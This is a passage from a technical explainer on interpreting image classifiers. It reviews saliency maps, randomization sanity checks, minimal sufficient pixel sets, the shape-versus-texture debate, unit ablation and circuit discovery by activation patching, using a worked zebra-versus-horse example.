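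In a trained network, whose filters are not random, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the picture. Nie and colleagues argue that the trained convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, but do so in the same way for every class. They tested this on the trained network VGG-16 by comparing maps for different labels on the same picture. Across 10,000 pictures, the gradient maps differed much more between labels than the guided maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

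Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for the same fault in LRP with the z⁺ rule and several related methods. Each backward step multiplies the relevances by a table of numbers, none of them negative. Repeated multiplication of this kind gradually erases the starting point. Suppose each step passes 60% of a unit's relevance straight down and 40% to its neighbour:

| Backward steps | Relevance starting from "zebra" | Relevance starting from "horse" |
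|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three steps, the two labels have nearly the same map. In VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one picture were practically identical. Including negative contributions would counteract this. Methods that use the true gradient, such as Grad-CAM, do not have this problem.

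Researchers had already noticed the maps' insensitivity to the class and tried to fix it, for example by subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. Sixt and colleagues say such fixes make the maps more sensitive to the class but leave the underlying convergence in place. They also suggest that few people noticed the fault because the standard image collections show one kind of object per picture, so a map that highlights that object looks right even if it doesn't depend on the label.

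### What the randomization test can decide

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticize the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network's map may highlight the digit, and so may a correct map of the trained network. The two maps would then match even though the method is not at fault.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, from two groups of classes. The label always came from the first group, which included espresso, so the network could ignore the other photograph. The guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for a random network. Guided backpropagation thus passed the test, which they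 conclude is too weak to choose between methods.

This result is compatible with the theory. Baboons never determined the label in this task, so training could make the convolutional layers filter them out of every picture. A map that reflects this filtering correctly shows that the network ignores the baboon. It still might not show why the label was "espresso" and not "banana", since the filters let both objects through.

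Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Several of them helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the ranking, but their arguments can be checked. They first argue that the test rewards noise. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is about zero for unrelated noise. A method that produced random dots would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights, and gradient maps could score well partly because they are noisy.

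Their second argument is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers barely respond to a lake surface, no upper layer can make the lake relevant, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomization. In a ResNet, the shortcut connections also carry information past a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet, the 1,000 class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. They also found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants were better than gradient maps at identifying regions that lower the score when blurred.

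Both objections are reasons not to rank methods by the test, but Binder and colleagues accept it as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map at all. Neither objection justifies using a map that ignores the label. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found that fault without the problems of randomization, by leaving the trained network intact and computing the map for a different class. The blurring result doesn't justify using such a map either, because blurring the only object in a picture lowers the score for that object's class whichever label the map was meant to explain.

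The most recent paper found in a limited search, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025), explains guided backpropagation, LRP and two related methods with a single theory. All four discard negative terms during the backward pass, which aligns the map with the input even when the weights are randomized. Zheng and colleagues propose reading such a map as the part of the input that the network used, rather than as a score for each pixel. Read this way, the map shows more about processing than recognition, because the same patches may pass through the network for a zebra and a horse.

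Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, agree with Adebayo and colleagues that an explanation has to depend on the model, but disagree about how much one can infer from a particular amount of change in the map.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best argument for maps is that researchers have used them to discover what determines a label. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local image patterns statistically. Both recognized horses very accurately in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. On some photographs, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures contained such text.

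Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's output. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse". This second result concerns recognition in the full sense, because the tag made the classifier choose one label over another.

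The map worked here because the location of the highlighted pixels was almost enough to identify what the classifier had detected, since the corner held little except the tag. A bright patch on a zebra's flank leaves many more possibilities open. The editing proved the claim, but nobody would have known what to edit without the map.

To avoid reading thousands of maps by eye, Lapuschkin and colleagues also shrank the maps to a common size and used a program to group similar ones. They identified four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Using the same procedure, they found a fault in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting its maps by hand. The network needs square pictures, so software had padded the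 borders of the others. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

### Adding "what" to "where"

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, tries to add information that ordinary maps leave out by making a separate map for each unit or group of units. It runs LRP backwards from the class score to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of the chosen unit or group, and sets the rest in that layer to zero. It then carries the remaining relevance back to the pixels. To find out what a unit stands for, the investigator looks at pictures in which it was most relevant to a class score, rather than just most active.

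In the four-cell example, the neck had a value of 2.5 in the map for "zebra". Splitting the relevance by feature gives:

| Cell | From stripes | From mane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neck | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 4 |

An investigator can now see that the neck is bright for two reasons. Choosing pictures by relevance also excludes units that are active but don't influence the score, because they receive no relevance.

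But the investigator still has to name the units by looking at pictures, and a unit that mixes stripes with manes will get a misleading name. The method uses LRP's backward rules, so with the z⁺ rule its maps may lose their connection to the selected unit, just as ordinary maps lose theirs to the class. As with ordinary maps, the result also depends on which score is explained, so the table counts the mane as evidence for "zebra" although it favours "horse".

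### When a map is evidence about recognition

Suppose the engineer's network labels the photograph of the foggy zebra "horse", and a map for "horse" highlights the animal's head. She should first make a map for "zebra" from the same photograph. If the two maps are identical, the method is insensitive to the label, and she has learned only which parts of the picture the method highlights whatever the label. If they differ, she can replace both with a single map of score(horse) − score(zebra), which removes evidence that supports both labels equally. She should also look at the negative regions, since the standard ReLU would hide any place where faint stripes still favoured "zebra".

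Another check is to randomize the classifier's weights and compute the map again. If the map doesn't change at all, it is useless for explaining how the classifier recognizes objects. A large change proves little, because a noisy map would also change.

If the head is still bright in the map of the difference, she can hypothesize that the network's evidence for "horse" came from there. She has evidence about recognition only if altering the head shrinks the lead of "horse" more than altering a similar area elsewhere does. Even then, the map doesn't show whether the network responded to the shape of the head, the mane, or the lack of visible stripes, which the fog had hidden. She could compare maps for separate features or look for the same pattern in many other foggy photographs, but the most direct test is to change one of the three in the picture and leave the other two alone.

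## Changing the image to find what the label depends on

The engineer can test her guesses about the foggy zebra without looking inside the network. She edits the photo to add dark stripes to the animal's flank, leaves its head and mane alone, and runs the classifier again. If the label changes from "horse" to "zebra", the lack of visible stripes had kept the classifier from choosing "zebra". The test requires only pictures and the labels the network returns, so it also works on commercial systems whose activations outsiders can't read.

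### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the label

Instead of adding something to the picture, she could cover most of it and ask how little is enough. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, turn this question into a definition. An explanation of the label is a set of pixels S that meets two conditions when the rest of the picture has a plain background colour:

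1. With only S visible, the network gives the same label as for the whole picture.
2. No smaller set contained in S does the same.

The first condition applies the looser sense of sufficiency to pixels, and the second rules out the trivial answer that the whole picture is sufficient. We can try the definition on the four-cell zebra from the discussion of attribution maps by masking whole cells.

| Visible cells | Zebra score | Horse score | Label |
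|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 0 | Zebra |
| Flank | 1.5 | −1 | Zebra |
| Neck | 2.5 | 1 | Zebra |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The flank and the neck are each a minimal sufficient set. Neither is necessary, because the label stays the same when we cover only one of them. An investigator who found only the flank would have a correct explanation by this definition but wouldn't know that the neck is also sufficient.

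The definition comes from Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality, which tests whether one event caused another by setting variables to chosen values and working out what would follow. Chockler and Halpern adapted the theory to image classifiers in 2024, and *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents ReX, a search tool based on it. In the causal model, each pixel is set to 1 for its original value or 0 for a masking value, and the output is 1 if the label stays the same. The model assumes that changing one pixel leaves the others as they were. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that an object placed in front of another doesn't alter the pixels that remain visible. They also note the odd consequence that if the network already labels a fully masked picture "zebra", the explanation of "zebra" is the empty set,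 so the result depends on the masking value.

Finding an exact explanation is impractical. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, each of which can be kept or hidden, and the number of possible combinations has more than 15,000 digits. Sun and colleagues note that the problem is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which nobody has found an efficient general method.

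Both groups therefore use approximations. Sun and colleagues make 2,000 randomly masked copies of the picture and count how often the label stays the same when each pixel is visible and when it is masked. They rank the pixels by these counts and add them to a blank picture, highest first, until the label returns. Later pixels may make an earlier one unnecessary, so the result is sufficient but may not be minimal. ReX divides the picture at random into four rectangles, tests their combinations, and subdivides the rectangles that preserve the label. It averages the results of 20 random starts to rank the pixels, then adds them in order as Sun and colleagues do.

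On ImageNet photographs, the sufficient sets that ReX found covered an average of 3.3% of the picture for a ResNet-50 and 16.9% for a vision transformer. A photograph of a starfish had four separate sufficient sets. On a photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the label, but the front tyre was enough only with a sliver of the rear one.

Sun and colleagues found that the face under a cowboy hat was enough for a network to label an image "cowboy hat", and they call this a flaw in the network's reasoning. But the hat alone may also have been enough, and a search that stops at the first sufficient part of the image it finds can't rule this out.

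### Deleting and inserting pixels

Attribution maps also rank pixels, and researchers use similar experiments to grade the rankings. To plot a deletion curve, they mask pixels from the highest-ranked down and record the network's confidence in the label. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank picture and add pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the area under the deletion curve should be small and the area under the insertion curve large.

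Chockler and colleagues found that the two grades can conflict for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They divided each curve by the network's confidence in the whole picture, so an area above 1 means the network was often more confident with part of the picture missing. GradientSHAP is related to integrated gradients.

| Method | Share of picture needed for the label | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
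|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Chockler and colleagues attribute their tool's poor results on the deletion test to the test itself. Deleting one arm of the starfish leaves other sufficient sets that still support the label, so confidence stays high even if the ranking is accurate. This explanation favors their own tool, but the four-cell zebra illustrates the same problem. GradientSHAP may also have an unfair advantage on this test. If its top-ranked pixels are scattered, deleting them speckles the whole picture, which could confuse the network regardless of where the evidence is.

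In any test that masks pixels, a network's confidence may fall because of the grey holes themselves and not because of what they cover, since the network was trained on photographs without holes. Hooker and colleagues used a proposed remedy, retraining, in a 2019 benchmark of attribution methods. They masked the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in both the training and test pictures, trained a new network on the masked pictures, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on pictures with holes, low accuracy probably means that the masked pixels contained information about the class that the rest of the picture lacks.

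However, the test no longer concerns the original network. Like a probe, a new network may learn to use evidence that the original did not use.

### Confident labels from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, combined minimal sets with retraining. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Their search repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels, about 51, remained. The remaining specks looked meaningless. Four people who tried to classify them were right 19.2% of the time, against 10% for guessing. These are the results for a ResNet with 18 layers:

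| Network trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | Whole pictures | 95.2% |
| Whole pictures | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Whole pictures | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

On average, the network was slightly more confident about the specks than about the whole pictures. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see none. They take the success of the retrained networks as proof that the specks are real statistical patterns in the collection, not a quirk of one overconfident network.

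The retraining result is weaker than it looks, because the positions of the surviving pixels might reveal what the original network predicted. Carter and colleagues selected pixels that supported the predicted label, partly to avoid giving away the correct label of misclassified pictures. If the positions do reveal the prediction, a new network could reach 95% accuracy by learning to infer the original network's predictions from them. Without retraining, a second ResNet of the same design correctly classified only 25.8% of the images reduced to the first one's selected pixels, so two networks that are about equally accurate can need quite different pixels.

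On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a picture's pixels to classify it with at least 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

The plate may have been enough for "pizza", but an equally small set of pixels on the pizza itself could also be enough, and the search determines which set is found. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that for one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the search broke ties. On photographs in which people had outlined the objects, about 64% of the pixels in the sets ReX found for a ResNet-50 lay on the object. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks and confidence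 thresholds differ. Carter and colleagues still show that a confident, correct label is poor evidence that the network found anything a person would call the object.

### Shape or texture

Finding a set of pixels that is enough to produce the label doesn't show whether their texture, colour or outline mattered, and neither does a bright area on a saliency map. Researchers have argued since 2018 about which of these properties convolutional networks use, and the answer depends heavily on how the image is altered.

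*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a classifier that cannot use an object's overall shape. The classifier, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 modified so that each of its final features depends on only one small patch of the image. It computes class scores for every patch and averages them, which discards the patches' positions. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Because the scores are averages, one can see exactly which patches raised them. For the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up in photographs, the strongest evidence was often fingers against a greenish background.

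BagNet shows that small patches are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but ordinary networks may not work this way. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a program that preserves local patterns but destroys their arrangement. The accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognize.

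Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set the two properties against each other. They had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which networks recognized poorly, but such pictures are so unlike photographs that the failure was hard to interpret. So they used a style-transfer program to give the shape of one object the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

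shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%, so the preference for texture came from the training pictures and not from the architecture alone.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the hybrid pictures. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, so the pictures contained more texture than shape. The human participants also answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

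Their own experiment weakened one property at a time, without making properties conflict. They cut pictures into 9 pieces and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, or into 36 pieces to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

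| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The effect of training is well supported, because the two ResNets share an architecture. The conclusion that networks rely mainly on local shape is less secure, because the treatments were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the experiment left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left 18% of the shape. Shuffling also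 creates straight seams that photographs don't contain, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. But they found similar patterns in other image collections using alternative treatments, including a stronger blur.

Part of the disagreement is about words. The 36 pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so what Burgert and colleagues call local shape is roughly the size of a BagNet patch. They count a flamingo's beak as a local shape, while Brendel and Bethge count it as a local feature. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles standing side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape.

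The results of the two main experiments can also both be right, because the experiments measure different things. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points to the score for "cat" for a cat's fur and 2 for its shape, and adds the same points to the score for "elephant" for an elephant's skin and shape.

| Picture | Cat score | Elephant score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with its fur smoothed away | 2 | 0 | Cat |
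| Cat's shape with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | Elephant |

This classifier labels by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet it doesn't need texture to recognize a cat. The hybrid pictures show which property puts one label ahead of a particular rival, while suppressing a property tests whether the classifier needs it. Accuracy falls without local shape, but if it falls about equally for every class, the network may need local shape to process any object, just as it needs the edge filters.

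Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise further doubts about the hybrids. People naming the textures agreed only weakly with one another, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When networks could choose from all their labels rather than just the 16 categories, they named the shape in about 4% of the hybrids and the texture in about 21%, so the well-known ratio leaves out most of their answers. The ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either property, since 8% shape and 2% texture answers give the same value as 80% and 20%.

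Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures and scores each by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position among all labels. A correct label in first place scores 1, and one in hundredth place scores 0.01. Texture accounts for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the hybrids. But the shapes come from objects chosen because their shape makes them easy to recognize, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the textures come from objects chosen for their recognizable texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The test therefore shows that either property can be enough for the network to recognize an object when that property is distinctive, but not which property it would rely on more for a zebra, which has both.

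Another method keeps the local pieces and changes only their arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures in which the same pieces form two different objects, so a network that gets both right must have used the arrangement. Across 86 networks, neither ImageNet accuracy nor shape bias fully accounted for the scores. A network that prefers shape to texture in the hybrids may therefore still be recognizing outlines piece by piece.

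### Swapping the background

The plate around the pizza and the fingers around the tench raise the question of how much the surroundings contribute. A swap can answer it better than a mask, because the altered picture still shows an object in a scene. The cleanest design crosses two animals with two backgrounds and measures the gap between the zebra and horse scores in all four pictures. With invented numbers:

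| | On grassland | In a stable |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | 1 |
| Horse | −2 | −5 |

Changing the background shifts the gap by 3, and changing the animal shifts it by 6. The animal determines the label in all four pictures, although grassland shifts the gap towards "zebra" each time. If the horse on grassland had a gap of 1 instead of −2, the network would label it "zebra" because of the background. An investigator who tested only the two zebra pictures would miss this error, because the network would label both correctly.

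Cutting and pasting introduces artifacts, such as hard edges and mismatched light. To control for these, one can paste the zebra onto a different stretch of grassland. If the gap shrinks there too, some of the effect comes from the pasting.

The published evidence at hand for this design is limited. Carter and colleagues mention earlier work in which classifiers proved fragile when researchers transplanted an object into another picture. Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda onto 1,000 unrelated pictures, and two networks labelled all of them "red panda". The pasted part was therefore sufficient for the label across a wide range of backgrounds. But the set contains only pictures that received this label, so it can't show how often the background would have determined the label instead. The source tag that made a classifier label a Ferrari "horse" is clearer evidence that something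 other than the object can determine the label.

### The same labels from different mechanisms

Unlike readouts and feature descriptions, these experiments all measure the label or its score directly. If painting stripes on a horse's flank changes the label from "horse" to "zebra", the network used the stripes and didn't merely contain information about them. The experiments show what the label depends on, but they show only indirectly how the network computes it.

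In the four-cell zebra, the network adds up the evidence from all cells. Another network might use only the cell with the strongest evidence. Both would output "zebra" whether the flank, the neck or both were visible, so no experiment that covers cells and records only labels could distinguish them. Recording the scores would help, because the gap for the whole picture is 4 if the network adds the evidence and 2.5 if it uses only the strongest cell.

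BagNet's scores correlate at up to 0.88 with those of VGG-16, but Brendel and Bethge warn that this is only a first hint, because it doesn't reveal how the networks reached each decision. So they also masked patches one at a time and all together. In BagNet, the separate effects of masking distant patches must add up to the joint effect. In VGG-16, they nearly did for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but in deeper networks the sum was further from the joint effect. A well-chosen set of alterations can therefore rule out some mechanisms. The causal model behind ReX isn't meant to do this, since it represents the entire network as a single step from pixels to label.

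Changing the image can't reveal some differences between classifiers. The earlier classifier with separate units for stripes and mane gives the same scores as the one with the mixed units P and Q for every photograph, even one that has been masked, repainted or pasted together from others. To find out which of the two networks she has, the engineer must change the units themselves.

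## Removing, swapping and isolating parts of the network

The engineer can set a unit to zero with one line of code, but she can't test every combination of a network's thousands of units. The weights can help her choose which units to test, because they determine how strongly each unit drives the units after it, and anyone with a copy of the network can read them.

### A car detector made of wheels and windows

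In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One unit in its later middle layers responds to cars. This unit has a small grid of weights for each unit in the previous layer, and a positive weight means that activity at that position excites the car unit. The weights for window detectors are positive at the top of their grids and those for wheel detectors are positive at the bottom, so the car unit responds most to windows above wheels.

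Pictures that activate the unit would show cars, but not how the network computes the unit's response to them. The weights also let researchers predict that a car with its wheels on the roof should excite the unit less, and so should an ordinary car if someone reduces the weights for wheels. Olah and colleagues consider circuits falsifiable for this reason. They also describe a more elaborate circuit, in which separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other over three layers before later units respond to both orientations. They had not yet tested that account by editing the weights.

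The car circuit explains the value of one unit but doesn't show that any label depends on that unit. The next layer makes this harder to settle because of superposition: the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of creating another pure car unit. Removing one of these "dog" units might also lower the scores for cars.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, draw such graphs automatically for single pictures. They train a small network to find a mask that hides most of the picture while preserving the classifier's label and its activations. For one photograph of a dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. They then run the masked picture through the classifier, keep the most active channels in each layer, and score the links from the final features to a class by:

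link score = |weight| × |activity of the feature|

Taking absolute values hides whether a feature raises or lowers a class's score. In the two-feature zebra example, stripes have a value of 2 and a weight of −1 for "horse", while the mane has a value of 1 and a weight of 2. Both links to "horse" get an absolute value of 2, although the mane raises the horse score and the stripes lower it. Suhail and colleagues add gradients as a second measure and describe the resulting circuit as sufficient for the prediction. But they report no experiment that left only that circuit working, so their graph is a hypothesis about which channels matter.

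### Removing units and measuring the damage to each class

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment on VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. The network's last convolutional layer has 512 units, many of which match objects that are not among the training labels. One unit responds to aeroplanes so reliably that its activity alone separates ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy.

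For each class, they ranked the 512 units by how much accuracy on that class fell when they set each one to zero on its own. They then set groups of units to zero, without retraining the network, and tested it on new photographs. The test for "ski resort" gave equal weight to ski resorts and all other scenes combined, so a network that always answered "ski resort" would score 50%.

| Units set to zero | Ski resorts against other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
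|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The 20 most important are necessary for recognizing the class and nearly sufficient within their layer, but they matter little to the average class. An edge filter would matter to the average class. The pattern also holds for other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, average accuracy on that class fell to 53.0%, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

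The average over all classes can still hide large losses in a few of them. A drop of 0.7 points could mean that ten of the 365 classes lost 25 points each, and those ten might be the other snowy scenes. The test also doesn't compare ski resorts with any specific other class. A snow detector helps to distinguish a ski resort from an airport terminal but would do little to distinguish it from a snow-covered village, and the 81.4% figure combines easy comparisons with hard ones.

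*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports similar results for a network trained on the same kind of scenes. For more than half of the units in one layer of AlexNet, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%, and the largest drop was 50%. These figures count only the class that each unit's removal hurt most, out of hundreds, so chance probably inflates them somewhat. Removing the five most informative units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%.

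Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes match human concepts better than units important to only one. Different classes depend on different combinations of these units. Snow is evidence for several kinds of scene, just as a red eye is evidence for several birds, so a list of important units is an incomplete explanation unless it also describes how they combine.

### Swapping activations

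Setting a unit to zero may give later layers an input that no photograph would have produced. Activation patching avoids part of this problem by replacing the unit's activation with the one it had when the network processed another picture. The choice of picture determines what the experiment measures.

The method that Żukowska and colleagues call Vi-CD, short for Visual Circuit Discovery, uses the pairs of original and inpainted pictures described earlier. Vi-CD patches connections between parts of a vision transformer, so it can cut what one attention head sends to one later layer while leaving the head's other connections alone. To find a circuit for "zebra", it proceeds as follows:

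1. Take 128 zebra photographs that the network labels correctly, and make a copy of each without the zebra.
2. List the connections by which attention heads and MLP layers pass their contributions to later layers and to the class scores. At the start, all of them belong to the candidate circuit.
3. Take one connection and let it carry the activations from the copy.
4. If the zebra score barely changes, drop the connection from the circuit and leave the copy's activations in place. Otherwise, restore the photograph's activations.
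5. Repeat this for the other connections, then measure how often the network still outputs "zebra".

At every stage, a part v of the network receives a mixture of the two runs:

input to v = sum over earlier parts u of [i(u,v) × r(u, photograph) + (1 − i(u,v)) × r(u, copy)]

Here r is what u contributes when the network processes the picture named in the brackets, and i(u,v) is 1 if the connection from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The threshold for "barely changes" differs by class and network. For zebras in ViT-B, a base-sized vision transformer, it was about 0.05.

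To keep the search manageable, Żukowska and colleagues treat all the heads in a block as one receiver, but still treat each head as a separate sender. A ViT-B with 12 blocks of 12 heads then has about 2,000 connections. Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of these connections, or about 200. The best competing method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of patching it, needed roughly ten times as many for similar accuracy.

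The result shows that about 200 connections, 10% of the total, are enough to carry the difference that the zebra makes when the other 90% carry the activations from the copy. Those activations include everything the network computes about the grass, the light and the rest of the scene, so the result does not show that the network recognizes zebras with only 10% of its connections.

### What the inpainted copy cancels

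To illustrate what Vi-CD keeps and drops, suppose three connections lead directly to the zebra score, which is 6 for the intact photograph.

| Connection | Carries in the photograph | Carries in the copy | Zebra score after patching only this connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mane | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Grassland | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Grassland drops out of the circuit because it contributes the same amount in both pictures. This is useful for isolating the object's contribution, since it also removes processing that responds only to the scene. Żukowska and colleagues count it as an advantage that connections carrying background cues show no difference and so stay out of the circuit. But the grassland still adds 2 to the score. Setting that connection to zero would lower the score to 4, and on a foggy photograph this might change the label. An investigator therefore can't tell from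 a Vi-CD circuit whether a classifier relies on the background, and has to test that separately, for example with a picture of the zebra in a stable.

If grassland alone were enough for the label "zebra", the network would also output "zebra" for the copy, and a circuit with no connections would pass the accuracy test.

Processing of the object itself does not cancel out between the two pictures, so a Vi-CD circuit covers more than recognition. Edge filters respond strongly to the zebra's flank and weakly to the plain grass that replaces it, so connections that pass on edges differ between the pictures and may belong in the circuit. Connections that respond to the mane also stay in the circuit, even though the mane favours "horse", because Vi-CD measures only the zebra score.

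Replacing the zebra with a horse instead of grass would come closer to isolating recognition. Activity that both animals cause equally would cancel, and patching would identify the connections that distinguish them. The investigator would also have to measure the difference between the zebra and horse scores instead of the zebra score alone.

### Whether a zebra circuit rejects a horse

Żukowska and colleagues tested each class circuit on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every animal would get a perfect score. The circuit's output must depend on the picture to some extent, because the network has to output "zebra" for the photograph even though most connections carry activations from a copy without a zebra, but the circuit might respond to any four-legged animal.

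One of two relevant experiments in the appendices joined the circuits of two classes and tested the result on pictures of both. The paper reports that the joined circuits can tell the classes apart without further training. If the first circuit always pushed towards "church" and the second always towards "parachute", the same label would tend to win for every picture, and about half of the answers would be wrong. At least one of the two circuits must therefore respond differently to the two classes. The experiment doesn't show how a single circuit behaves on pictures of other classes, and the ten classes used, which include a fish, a church and a parachute, are easy to tell apart.

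In the other experiment, Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits directly on mixed sets of pictures, half from each of two classes. Most connections in these two-class circuits also appeared in the separate circuits of both classes. They infer that the network tells two classes apart along the same pathways it uses to recognize each one.

If two classes share the same connections, a list of those connections can't explain why one label scored higher than the other. The same connection may carry evidence for "church" in one picture and for "parachute" in the next, so the investigator would have to compare what the shared connections carry for each class.

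The similarities between circuits fit this reading. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share far more connections with each other than with the circuit for "revolver", which resembles those for other guns. The connections shared by the corgi circuits can help distinguish a corgi from a revolver but may not help distinguish the two breeds. The network could distinguish the breeds by the few connections that differ, or by different activity along the ones they share.

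### Suppressing the influence of a written word

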